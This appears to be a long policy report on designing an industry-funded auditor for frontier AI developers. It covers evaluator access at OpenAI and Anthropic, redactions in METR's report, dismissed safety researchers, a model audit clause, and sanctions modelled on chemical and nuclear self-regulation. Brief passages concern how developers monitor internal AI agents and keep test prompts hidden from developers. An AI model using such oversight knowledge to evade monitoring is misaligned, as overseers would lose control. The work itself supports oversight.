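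Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that OpenAI's four assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two seemed able to talk to employees at all. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of an assessor's team. (The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI.) In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Nightingale researchers thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

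OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI saying that its assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", and reports that the company plans more embedded engagements in the longer term. OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time". It also said that assessors can ask to speak to additional employees.

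The critics are right that these terms fall short of Altman's promise, because an employee doesn't need permission to speak to most colleagues and can read at least some of their messages. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not kept the promise, but he welcomes the agreements because nobody forced the company to make them. Apollo's right to publish the limits on its work is worth copying, since it helps readers judge how much weight to give a favourable report.

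Anthropic's terms have gaps too. It chose its evaluator, as OpenAI did. Its ban on sharing architecture could prevent METR from judging how well people can monitor a new design. METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, reviewed one chapter of a risk report and needed Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes that the company admits the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank can't send its examiners away. A member-funded auditor can get some of the same protection by making access a condition of membership, with the notice period and exit payment described earlier.

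### What redaction costs the reader

On 5 November METR published a report on how fast Anthropic was improving its models. It had studied the question from 12 August to 29 October, using interviews with staff and data on training, computing and unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, but this estimate was also very uncertain.

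In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers can't check it. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

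METR saw no evidence of major obstacles that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this and had changed its mind several times. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of these possible obstacles. That analysis affects how worried a reader should be, but an outside expert who thought that METR had underestimated a shortage of computing power, for example, couldn't challenge its reasoning without seeing it.

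The redactions also make it harder to hold Anthropic to its own rules. After reading her colleagues' report, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety framework. Outsiders can't check her conclusion against the evidence. Anthropic said it would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the framework, but the public would have to compare that analysis with a report Anthropic had redacted.

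Anthropic's reason for the cuts deserves some weight. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his explanation that the details were commercially sensitive and might also give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. This could well be true of a training technique. But a developer could use the same argument to withhold almost any fact about its progress, and here the safety argument coincided with the commercial interests of Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

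McCandlish also said that this project was separate from the embedded evaluators. For the November report, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, but under the October agreement it can only require cuts in narrow categories. Whether future reports contain more evidence depends on how the company defines those categories, because "information that could help competitors" would cover nearly everything it removed in November.

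The public still learned something from METR's access that it wouldn't have learned otherwise. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR read both the public and private versions of a risk report Anthropic had issued in August, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". That conclusion is useful even to readers who can't see the private version. In 2025, METR had similarly reviewed redacted and unredacted drafts of an earlier Anthropic report and commented on the redactions.

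A member-funded auditor can reduce how much information readers lose to redactions in several ways. It can replace an exact figure with a range, such as "between 20 and 50 models" for a member that trained 37. It can have a second auditor read the full text and state whether the evidence supports the conclusion. It can also put an expiry date on redactions, because a training method that is valuable today may be common knowledge in 18 months. A member that wants to keep a passage secret for longer should have to ask again and give its reasons.

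### What six days on site allow

A developer can also limit an audit by keeping it short, even if the auditor is shown everything. After the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records. According to Mother Jones, they first had two days on site. OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

They couldn't read all the material in that time and had to "heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. Tomek Korbak, then OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigators, still credits them with revealing the scale of the incident.

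Six days allow little time for an audit. Three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours between them. If it takes two minutes to read a record properly, they can read 4,320 records, slightly more than the 4,000 alerts that A received in one quarter in the earlier example. They would have no time left for interviews, comparing notes, or following up anything that looked odd.

A member-funded auditor will probably need AI tools to help with the reading. But its staff should reread a random sample of what the tools processed and publish how often the tools were wrong. The auditor also needs its own computing power, or a member could slow down the analysis as well as the visit.

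The contract should start the audit period only when the auditor has received what it asked for, and extend it by a day for every day of delay, because a longer visit doesn't help if the member supplies the evidence late. Auditors should also be able to come back, since they often think of their best questions while writing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months, and a clear procedure for urgent concerns. GovAI would start by assessing how developers monitor the agents they use internally, what those agents are allowed to do, and how well the models are aligned.

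Continuous access suits a body whose inspectors know what they are looking for. It costs more, and inspectors who work among a member's staff all year may adopt the staff's point of view, which is another reason to rotate them. Each new team can use the previous team's notes.

### When employees talk to auditors

In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

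Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him in person that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said that OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces his post. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang warned the remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next.

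OpenAI denies all of this. It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three researchers described in their public letter. The company also said it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and remains committed to outside assessors (full statement in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report whose sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

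Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. If Korbak is right, OpenAI punished him for doing his job, and if OpenAI is right, its contact person and its managers had very different ideas of what he could tell METR. Either way, cautious engineers at OpenAI who watched this happen would probably answer auditors' questions as briefly as possible.

Before the auditors arrive, employees therefore need a written rule about what they can tell them. The simplest version lets employees discuss anything within the scope of an audit except a short list of subjects, such as customers' data. The member should also agree that an employee who tells the auditor something in good faith doesn't breach their duty of confidentiality, even if the subject turns out to be on the list. This rule rightly does not protect an employee who knowingly copies the model files onto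 a private laptop.

The auditor should choose whom it interviews and speak to them without a manager or company lawyer in the room. Employees should also be able to contact the auditor without going through the member's computers. Under a rule like the one at OpenAI, where Apollo has to involve the company when an unapproved employee approaches it, the company would learn who had come forward.

An audit report can reveal a source even if the interview was private. If only two people run a monitoring system and the auditor reports that it failed in March, their manager has an even chance of guessing who mentioned it. To protect the source, the auditor can interview the whole team, including people who have nothing to tell, and look for a record that confirms the failure. If there is no record, the auditor may have to describe the problem in more general terms.

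Finally, employees need some protection against dismissal. The member knows who its official contacts are, such as Korbak, so before dismissing one it can give written reasons and let an independent referee review the case. It could suspend the person's access to sensitive systems immediately but would keep paying them until the referee decides. An employee who spoke to the auditor in confidence should have the same right to a review, and the auditor would confirm the conversation to the referee only if the employee asked. Employment contracts should include these promises, because otherwise only the auditor could enforce them, and it might not be willing to quarrel with a member.

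### Holding the secrets of several competitors

Clubic reports that METR's team at Anthropic works separately even from METR colleagues who have other projects with the company. Anthropic says it withholds its architecture from evaluators because they may also work for other developers, though it will consider sharing such details after an internal review when there is a strong reason. A member-funded auditor works for several developers by design, so its members have even more reason to withhold such details.

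The auditor can assign each member a separate team with its own offices, computers and files. Inspectors would change teams only after a break of several months. But the auditor also has to compare members to recognise poor excuses. A small group of permanent staff could receive conclusions from all the teams, without model names or technical details. If one member's managers say that monitoring research runs would take a year, the group could tell the team auditing that member only that other developers had done it much faster.

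The most sensitive evidence should stay with the member. Inspectors can read it in a secure room on the member's premises, on computers that can't send anything out, and take away notes that both sides have checked for trade secrets. The check should remove only trade secrets, and the inspectors' original notes should stay locked in the room so that a referee can see what the member deleted. This is slower than copying everything to the auditor's office, but a thief who broke into that office would get the secrets of every member whose evidence was there. The auditor should therefore hold as little as it can, and never the model files.

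The auditor also has to hide its test questions from the members. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test set-up in which, according to three Google DeepMind researchers, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The researchers expect this to matter most for tests of cyberattack skills and tests run by governments. A joint body could use the same set-up for every member, which would also reassure B and C that A hadn't seen the questions early.

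Redaction becomes more sensitive when competitors pay for the report, because B and C will read what the auditor publishes about A and may notice details the public would miss. The auditor should apply the same redaction categories to every member and publish how many redactions each one required. If A removes 60 passages while B and C remove five each, A may have more to protect or more to hide, and readers can ask A to explain the difference.

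Disputes that the auditor and the member can't settle need a third party. A standing referee with a technical adviser could decide them within two weeks, and the auditor and all the members would accept both people in advance. The independent directors are a poor choice because they oversee the auditor, and the member would expect them to take the auditor's side. Suppose A wants to delete the sentence "staff reviewed 24 alerts late" because the number might reveal how many training runs it had. The referee could let A replace it with "staff reviewed about 12 percent of the sampled alerts late", which keeps the number of runs confidential and still tells readers how serious the problem was.

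### A model clause on access and publication

Founders could adapt the clause below, which sets out these rules. Its figures are illustrative, and a lawyer would have to fit the wording to the contract's governing law.

1. **Access.** For each requirement under audit, the member gives the auditor's named staff the access that an employee studying the same question would have. This covers all versions of its models, training records, safety documents, incident logs, internal messages, staff and premises.
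2. **Exclusions.** The member may withhold customers' data and legally privileged material. It may restrict details of model architecture and training methods to a secure room on its premises. It may not withhold anything because it is unfavourable.
3. **Time.** The member provides what the auditor requests within five business days. Each further day of delay extends the audit by a day. The auditor may return with questions for 12 months.
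4. **Interviews.** The auditor chooses whom to interview and speaks to them in private. Any employee may contact the auditor. The member does not try to find out who has done so.
5. **Protection of staff.** Information that an employee gives the auditor in good faith does not breach any duty to the member. The member does not penalise anyone for giving it. Before dismissing an official contact, the member states its reasons in writing. Any employee whom the member dismisses within 12 months of speaking to the auditor may ask the referee for a review, and receives full pay until the referee decides.
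6. **Confirmation.** If the auditor knows a fact only from interviews, it asks the member to confirm or correct it within ten business days. If the member does neither, the auditor may publish the fact as unconfirmed.
7. **Redactions.** The member receives a draft and has 15 business days to correct errors and request redactions. It may request them only for personal data, for details that would help someone carry out an attack, and for trade secrets that the auditor can't express as a range or a general description. Redactions of trade secrets expire after 18 months unless the referee extends them.
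8. **What the member can't redact.** The auditor always publishes the member's name, the verdict, the level of assurance, the access it lacked, and the number of redactions with the reason for each. It may say whether it considers them justified.
9. **Publication.** The auditor publishes its report within 30 business days of sending the draft and needs nobody's approval. A dispute delays only the words in dispute.
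10. **Missing evidence.** If the member withholds evidence that the auditor needs for a conclusion, the finding is "not verified".
11. **Urgent danger.** If the auditor believes that a system poses an immediate danger, it informs the member's chief executive and board on the same day.
12. **Secrecy.** The auditor uses what it learns only for its audits, keeps each member's information from the others, and reports any leak to the member concerned within 24 hours.
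13. **Disputes.** The referee decides any dispute under this clause within ten business days and publishes the result without the confidential details.

Members will probably resist the rule on unconfirmed facts most, because it lets the auditor publish a claim that only an employee has made. The auditor could offer to require two independent sources or give the member another ten days. It shouldn't accept OpenAI's version, in which a member can keep a fact out of the report indefinitely by declining to confirm it.

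Developers and auditors are also likely to disagree about access to internal messages. These contain gossip, private matters and half-formed ideas, and employees who know an auditor reads everything may move their frankest discussions elsewhere. The auditor could start with the channels that safety and monitoring teams use for work, and ask for others only when a particular finding depends on them.

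## Checking compliance and acting on breaches

A good contract lets inspectors enter a member's offices and release their report, but it doesn't make the member obey the requirements. To enforce them, the body needs to check routinely for breaches and set penalties severe enough that a member would rather comply than accept them. It also has to keep the member from leaving while it applies those penalties.

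### The audit cycle

The table follows an audit from the first visit to the appeal, with illustrative time limits.

| Step | What should happen | How a member can delay or dilute it | Sign of this |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scheduled audit** | The auditor checks every requirement once a year | Tidies up beforehand, or asks for new dates because of a launch | Staff review alerts faster just before the visit than in other months |
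| **Unannounced audit** | Inspectors arrive or log in without warning | Claims that nobody who can open the logs is available | A long gap between arrival and the first record, with edits to files in between |
| **Evidence request** | The member answers within five business days | Reads the request narrowly, or sends thousands of unsorted files | Many follow-up requests for the same item |
| **Sampling** | The auditor draws at random from a complete list | Leaves awkward systems off the list | The list accounts for less computing power than the member's bills |
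| **Draft finding** | The inspectors write down the evidence and a verdict | Lobbies them before they write | The verdict is milder than their notes |
| **Member's reply** | The member has 15 business days to correct errors of fact | Disputes the meaning of the rule, or produces new evidence on the last day | The "new" documents existed when the auditor first asked |
| **Final finding** | The auditor publishes within 30 business days of the draft | Threatens to sue, or asks to wait for the next audit | The wording changes although the evidence hasn't |
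| **Repair** | The member has 60 days to fix the fault | Offers a plan, a committee or a reorganisation | The milestones are all meetings and appointments |
| **Re-audit** | Different inspectors draw a fresh sample | Fixes only the cases in the first sample | Old cases are clean and new ones aren't |
| **Appeal** | An outside panel decides within 30 business days | Appeals everything to keep findings unsettled | It files on the last day and usually loses |

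Most of these tactics look innocent the first time, and some are. For example, a launch can clash with an audit. The auditor should therefore log the date of every step and compare the dates across members and years.

Scheduled visits suit long interviews and records of past decisions, which take time to find, while unannounced checks suit anything staff could tidy up in advance. Brundage and colleagues also want reviews after major events, such as a new release or a serious incident, and want findings to lapse once their assumptions no longer hold. A member that moves half its agents to a new platform should have to report the move, and the auditor should then mark the old finding as out of date.

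A larger sample makes the auditor more likely to catch a rare breach. If staff closed seven of last quarter's 4,000 alerts without reading them, a random sample of 200 would include at least one of the seven about 30 percent of the time. To raise that to 80 percent, the auditor would need to sample about 820. At two minutes a record, the extra reading would take one inspector about 21 hours. These figures assume that the list of alerts is complete and that the inspector recognises the breach when she sees it.

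The auditor should store a copy of the draft finding that nobody can alter before the member sees the draft. Any later change then needs a written reason, and a reviewer can count how many verdicts the auditor softened after the member replied. The auditor should consider evidence that arrives late but record the lateness as a separate breach.

Appeals protect members from careless auditors and from one another. Robert Pitofsky, then chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, argued in *Self Regulation and Antitrust* that clear and fair procedures help prevent abuses of self-regulation. So nobody from B or C should sit on the panel that hears A's appeal. The finding should stay public during the appeal, with a note that A disputes it, but any expulsion should wait for the result.

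### Responsible Care

The chemical industry wrote its own rules and punished nobody for breaking them. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Five years later the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. It contained more than 100 management practices but no targets for results. Members had to keep reducing waste, for example, but a company could comply by using less office paper.

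Each member assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could revoke a membership but had never expelled anyone under the programme. One of its directors called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the Responsible Care programme reduced pollution, using a federal database of factories' toxic emissions. It followed 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Members were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

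The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity because some can do far more harm per pound than others. They divided the amount of each chemical a factory released by the amount that the law treats as a reportable spill. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol.

They then estimated how much a factory of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit in that year. The gap between actual and expected emissions showed whether a factory was unusually dirty. They averaged these gaps for each company, giving larger factories more weight, and measured how the average changed from year to year.

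Companies that were dirtier than others in their branch were more likely to be members, as were companies in dirtier branches. Members also reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. Improvement sped up after 1990 because non-members improved faster, while members continued at roughly their old pace.

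When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test is weak because it relies only on companies that joined or left after 1990. The study is therefore good evidence that membership didn't speed up improvement, but weaker evidence that membership slowed it. Its models also explained little of the variation in emissions, and members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported more carefully.

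King and Lenox blame the lack of penalties. A company with a poor record could join to look like the careful ones (adverse selection), then relax because membership offered some protection from critics and lawsuits (moral hazard). But the programme covered more than emissions. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* describes interviews at 16 medium-sized chemical companies, all of which had become stricter with the distributors that carry and sell their products.

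Those distributors had their own programme, and their association did punish members. In 1995 it ended the memberships of three companies that refused to send their environmental policies to an outside verifier. In 1998 it voted for audits on members' premises, and it later ended nine more memberships because companies refused them. A distributor whose management systems failed the audit had a year to correct them and had to pay for a second audit. By April 2000 the verifier had completed more than 120 audits and found three companies that needed a second audit.

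Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four such programmes, using data on more than 4,000 companies in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. According to Lenox's summary in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (2003), dirtier companies were more likely to join at least one of the programmes, and cleaner companies another. The programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. Four programmes are too few to prove that expulsion explains the difference, since the industries differ in many other ways.

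In reply to the research, the chemical makers' association said it had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Andrew King writes in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes draw on outside pressure, such as the threat of regulation, and often have third parties check compliance.

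### What carries over to a few AI developers

AI audit bodies face the same risk that membership will signal compliance without requiring it. A developer that joins one can tell customers, courts and legislators that it follows accepted practice. If failing an audit has no consequences, the developer gets that benefit just by paying the levy.

The first members are likely to be the industry's leaders, so adverse selection matters less at the start than it will once other developers apply. With open membership, the body will admit some developers with poor records, but it can wait until they have passed a first full audit before stating publicly that they comply.

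Researchers could judge Responsible Care only because a law made members and non-members report the same emissions. AI has no equivalent database, and three companies are too few for any statistical method to reveal much. The body will have to publish comparable figures itself, such as how many alerts each member reviewed late.

The distributors accepted outside audits largely because the chemical manufacturers they dealt with had begun to inspect them anyway, each in its own way, and a single audit was less trouble. Nash suspects that codes work best when large companies enforce them on their trading partners. A bank or hospital that buys AI services could likewise ask for a current finding before it signs. Each customer should decide this for itself, because a joint boycott organised by the members would invite an antitrust case.

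### The ladder of sanctions

A new body could start with seven sanctions.

| Sanction | When the body uses it | What it costs the member | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Private grade** | After each yearly audit, in addition to the public verdicts | Embarrassment in front of the other chief executives | A chief executive can ignore it |
| **Letter to the board** | After a very poor grade or a missed repair deadline | Directors can't claim ignorance and may replace managers | It does little where a founder controls the votes |
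| **Published finding** | After every audit, with a second notice if the repair is late | Customers, staff and journalists learn of the failure | Readers may not understand how serious it is |
| **Loss of certification** | When a serious fault remains after the re-audit | The member can't tell customers that it complies | It matters only if customers ask |
| **Higher insurance cost** | When an insurer reads the finding | Larger premiums or less cover | The insurer decides, and may never ask |
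| **Expulsion** | When the member refuses access | Loss of membership and of the exit payment | The auditor can no longer see inside |
| **Referral to a public authority** | At any time if there is immediate danger, otherwise when other sanctions fail | An investigation, and perhaps legal penalties | The authority may lack power or interest |

The letter to the board should come with the full audit report, because directors can hardly judge their managers from a version those managers have edited. Brundage and colleagues recommend that boards receive the unredacted report.

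The nuclear industry's mutual insurer required utilities, as a condition of cover, to let INPO send it every evaluation report. An AI body can ask each member to sign a similar consent when it joins, so that the body doesn't have to seek permission once the member is in trouble. This will have no effect until an insurer carries enough of a developer's risk to care about the reports.

Sanctions should take effect automatically on set dates. For example, the letter would go to the board the day after a missed repair deadline, and the member would lose its certification 30 days later. The independent directors could postpone a step only by voting to do so and publishing their reasons. If every step needed a new decision, a member could gain time by arguing well at each meeting.

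### Peach Bottom

INPO used most of these sanctions against Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a January 1988 letter to the company's directors. Austin (1988), then the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found that the plant was getting worse. They told the chief executive that supervisors were unwilling to correct their staff and that plant managers doubted head office would support them if they did. INPO returned a year later, sooner than usual, and gave the plant its lowest grade. Pate wrote to the chief executive, met him privately and sent a team to check progress. In late 1986 the grade rose by one step. The NRC's chairman had also privately expressed concern to the chief executive.

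On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. According to *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company (PECo)* (Stello, 1988), NRC investigators had confirmed that control room operators had at times slept on duty, played video games or left their posts. The information came from General Electric engineers whom the utility had hired to make the operators behave more professionally. The engineers had first told the utility's managers, without success.

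INPO had identified the underlying problem, weak supervision, more than two years earlier. But Pate's chronology mentions no sleeping operators before the shutdown, although investigators later heard that nearly all the operators had slept or been inattentive at some point. Scheduled visits evidently didn't reveal what happened on an ordinary night shift.

After the shutdown, INPO went to the directors, and in August 1987 Pate told a board committee that the company's recovery plan left its basic approach unchanged. The chief operating officer objected that outside consultants had traced the problems to the plant alone. The next day the head of the consulting firm phoned Pate and said the opposite. In the autumn INPO again gave the plant its lowest grade, and the chief executive asked its inspectors why they were raising all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

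In December the company refused to show INPO the results of its internal investigation. After a long telephone call, it let one INPO manager read them at head office. He found seven inches of interview notes, no analysis, and signs of wider misconduct than the company had admitted.

Pate's letter of 11 January 1988 called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and held senior managers responsible. He also asked the company to send copies to its insurer, the other utilities that owned part of the plant, and the NRC. This put pressure on the managers from four directions without Pate publishing anything himself.

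Austin resigned on 3 February, according to the campaign group TMIA. In March the company named a new president and a new head of nuclear operations. James Everett, the chief executive, announced his retirement, although Philadelphia Electric Company (1988) said he would stay on the board and chair its executive committee. By March 1989, with the reactors still shut, the company had replaced managers at every level from the control room up and hired about half of the new ones from outside.

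The NRC also fined the company $1.25 million, which NRC (1988) described as its largest penalty ever against a utility. The company decided not to contest the fine (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1988). TMIA puts the loss from the shutdown at $58 million, more than 40 times the fine.

The shutdown and the letter both came before the resignations, so nobody can say how much each contributed. But more than two years of private grades and warnings had changed little while the plant was running. An AI body has no equivalent of the NRC to shut down a member, so it should involve the directors much sooner. If INPO had written to the whole board when it first gave the lowest grade, in January 1986, the directors would have had almost 15 months to act before the shutdown.

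### The price of skipping a test

A penalty deters a calculating company only if its cost, multiplied by the chance that the auditor detects the breach, exceeds the gain from the breach. Suppose a developer gains $200 million by skipping a safety test and releasing its model early. If the chance of detection is 30 percent, the penalty has to cost more than $200 million divided by 0.3, or about $667 million.

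A voluntary body can't collect such a fine. In the earlier funding example, leaving would cost the largest member, A, $100 million. Leaving would be cheaper than paying any larger fine, unless A also lost customers by leaving. With a 30 percent chance of detection, a $100 million fine deters only breaches worth less than $30 million.

Lenox notes that fines are also likely to raise antitrust concerns when an industry body imposes them. They could fail in court for the same reason as an excessive exit payment. Shareholders pay the fine, while the manager who skipped the test may already have collected a bonus for launching early.

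Raising the chance of detection to 80 percent reduces the necessary sanction to $250 million. This is still more than A would pay to leave, so the body also has to reduce what a developer keeps after it is caught. If the auditor detects the breach quickly and the developer has agreed in advance to withdraw an untested model, the developer might keep only $40 million of its gain. The table shows the smallest sanction that removes the expected profit.

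| Chance of detection | Developer keeps the whole $200m | Developer keeps only $40m |
|---|---|---|
| **30 percent** | $667m | $507m |
| **80 percent** | $250m | $90m |

Only the last figure, $90 million, is below the $100 million that A would pay to leave. The developer has a 20 percent chance of keeping $200 million and an 80 percent chance of keeping $40 million, which is worth $72 million on average. Dividing that by 0.8 gives $90 million.

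Several mediocre checks can together produce a high chance of detection. If random sampling catches a breach 30 percent of the time, unannounced visits 40 percent and employee reports 50 percent, and the checks fail independently, all three miss it only 21 percent of the time. They may not fail independently, because a secret project on hidden computers might escape both the sample and the visits.

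The calculation works for deliberate breaches. At Philadelphia Electric, operators slept on duty, but nobody stood to gain $200 million from it. Managers there ignored bad news, and larger penalties might have made them hide it more carefully. Early audits and firm repair deadlines probably do more good than a heavy fine when the cause is negligence.

### The trouble with expulsion

Expulsion may hurt the auditor more than the member, even though it seems to be the strongest sanction. If the auditor expelled A, it would lose $50 million a year, about 42 percent of its budget. It would also lose access to the developer that most needs watching, and A could go on training models.

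Members know this. A director who has to choose between expelling A and giving it another six months will find reasons to give it the six months. A member can also leave before the body acts. Nash reports that some chemical companies apparently resigned when their association pressed them to improve, so the association could still say it had never expelled anyone.

The chemical distributors partly solved this problem by expelling companies that refused verification and giving those that failed it time to improve. An AI body should make the same distinction, because a developer that refuses entry has already ended the auditor's access, so the body loses only that developer's money by expelling it. If a member fails verification but still allows access, the body can withdraw the member's certification, suspend its right to nominate secondees and charge it for more frequent audits.

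Even an expelled member should have to accept audits during its 12 months' notice. If it refuses, the body can ask a court to enforce the contract, though a judge may award damages instead of ordering access.

The body also needs to ensure that no member can leave quietly. When a member gives notice, the auditor should publish the date, the open findings and any audit in progress. After the member leaves, the auditor can still test its public models, as it does those of other non-members. Customers would learn that A left three weeks after receiving a draft finding on the security of its model files, and A could publish its own explanation.

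### Who checks the auditor

Members will appeal against harsh findings, so oversight of the auditors has to concentrate on lenient ones, which nobody appeals against. Brundage and colleagues list credible oversight of auditors among the conditions for their scheme.

The first safeguard is back-checks, which helped to keep auditors honest in Gujarat. If the body issues 90 findings a year, 30 for each of three members, a second team could recheck 18 of them, mostly ones where the verdict was "met". The second team should see the evidence but not the first verdict. If the teams disagree on four of the 18, the true rate of disagreement could be from about 6 to 48 percent, so the body should combine several years of results before it judges its own accuracy. It should still seek an explanation for each disagreement at once.

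Back-checkers on the body's payroll share its interests, so every three years outsiders should review the body as a whole. An academy of engineering or a public audit office could choose them, and they shouldn't work for a developer or hope to win contracts from the body. The reviewers need the same access as the body's inspectors. They should reread complete files, interview staff who have left and follow some breaches from discovery to repair. The body should publish their report with its reply.

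Statistics allow everyone else to watch. Each year the body should publish, for every member:

- how many requirements it met, failed or left unverified;
- how long it took to supply evidence;
- how many verdicts changed after it replied, and in which direction;
- how many repairs were late;
- how many findings the second team disputed.

If 15 of 40 draft verdicts of "not met" become "met" after the members reply, and none changes the other way, either the inspectors are careless or the members are too persuasive. A rising pass rate could also mean either that members have improved or that the auditor has become more lenient. The back-checks help to distinguish between these explanations.

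Finally, an ombudsman outside the chief executive's control should receive complaints about the auditor, answer them within a fixed time and publish a yearly summary. An inspector might report that her superior deleted a finding, a member might complain that an inspector leaked its plans, or a small developer might object that a rule shuts it out. The engineers at Peach Bottom first complained to the managers responsible, and the problem continued until they told someone outside. An inspector whose complaint concerns the independent directors should therefore be able to take it straight to the outside reviewers.

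## Connecting the body to law and public regulators

A member can escape any sanction a private body imposes on its own by paying the exit charge and leaving. Only a public authority can compel a developer that no longer consents. The founders can do without such an authority, seek recognition, where the law accepts the body's audits, or seek delegation, where the body enforces rules that a regulator approves.

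### What each relation to the state adds

A body with no link to the state has only the powers its contracts give it. Developers join voluntarily, and the heaviest sanction is expulsion. The body's independence depends on its charter, and if the directors grow lenient, no outsider can replace them. On the other hand, the founders don't have to wait for a legislature, and no politician can dismiss the board. SAFA would reportedly start with no link to the state.

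Recognition usually begins with a law that requires developers to have an audit. The public authority can accept the body's audits on certain conditions, such as a majority of independent directors, and stop accepting them if the body no longer meets those conditions. Developers don't have to join the body, because they can hire another auditor that the authority accepts. The authority can then impose legal penalties in response to an adverse finding.

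Guaranteed demand can make a recognised auditor careless. In 1975 the SEC began to use certain agencies' credit ratings in its rules on how much capital brokers must hold, and other regulators came to rely on them too. Many borrowers then needed those agencies' ratings whether or not investors trusted them. Before the 2008 financial crisis the agencies gave top grades to many mortgage securities that later failed. An authority should therefore recognise a body for only a few years at a time, and repeat some of its audits before renewing its recognition.

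When a regulator delegates oversight to the body, the law can require developers to be members in order to sell models, so a developer can't resign to avoid a penalty. FINRA works this way under the SEC. The regulator protects the body's independence from its members by rejecting weak rules, but the body becomes more exposed to politics.

American courts also limit how much power Congress can give a private organisation. In 2020 Congress put a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of national rules for horse racing. The Federal Trade Commission had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute, even if it disagreed with the policy. A federal appeals court held in 2022 that this gave the non-profit too much power. Congress then let the Commission change the rules itself, and another appeals court upheld the amended law in 2023. Courts have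 since disagreed about the authority's enforcement powers. A legislature that delegates to an AI body should at least let a public agency rewrite the body's rules and review its penalties.

A new body can start by contract and write its charter to qualify for later recognition. It has little reason to seek delegation until a law makes membership compulsory.

### What current law asks of outside auditors

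On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The state's House had passed the bill by 110 votes to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies the requirement to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later stages of training. From 1 January 2028, each must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and transparency.

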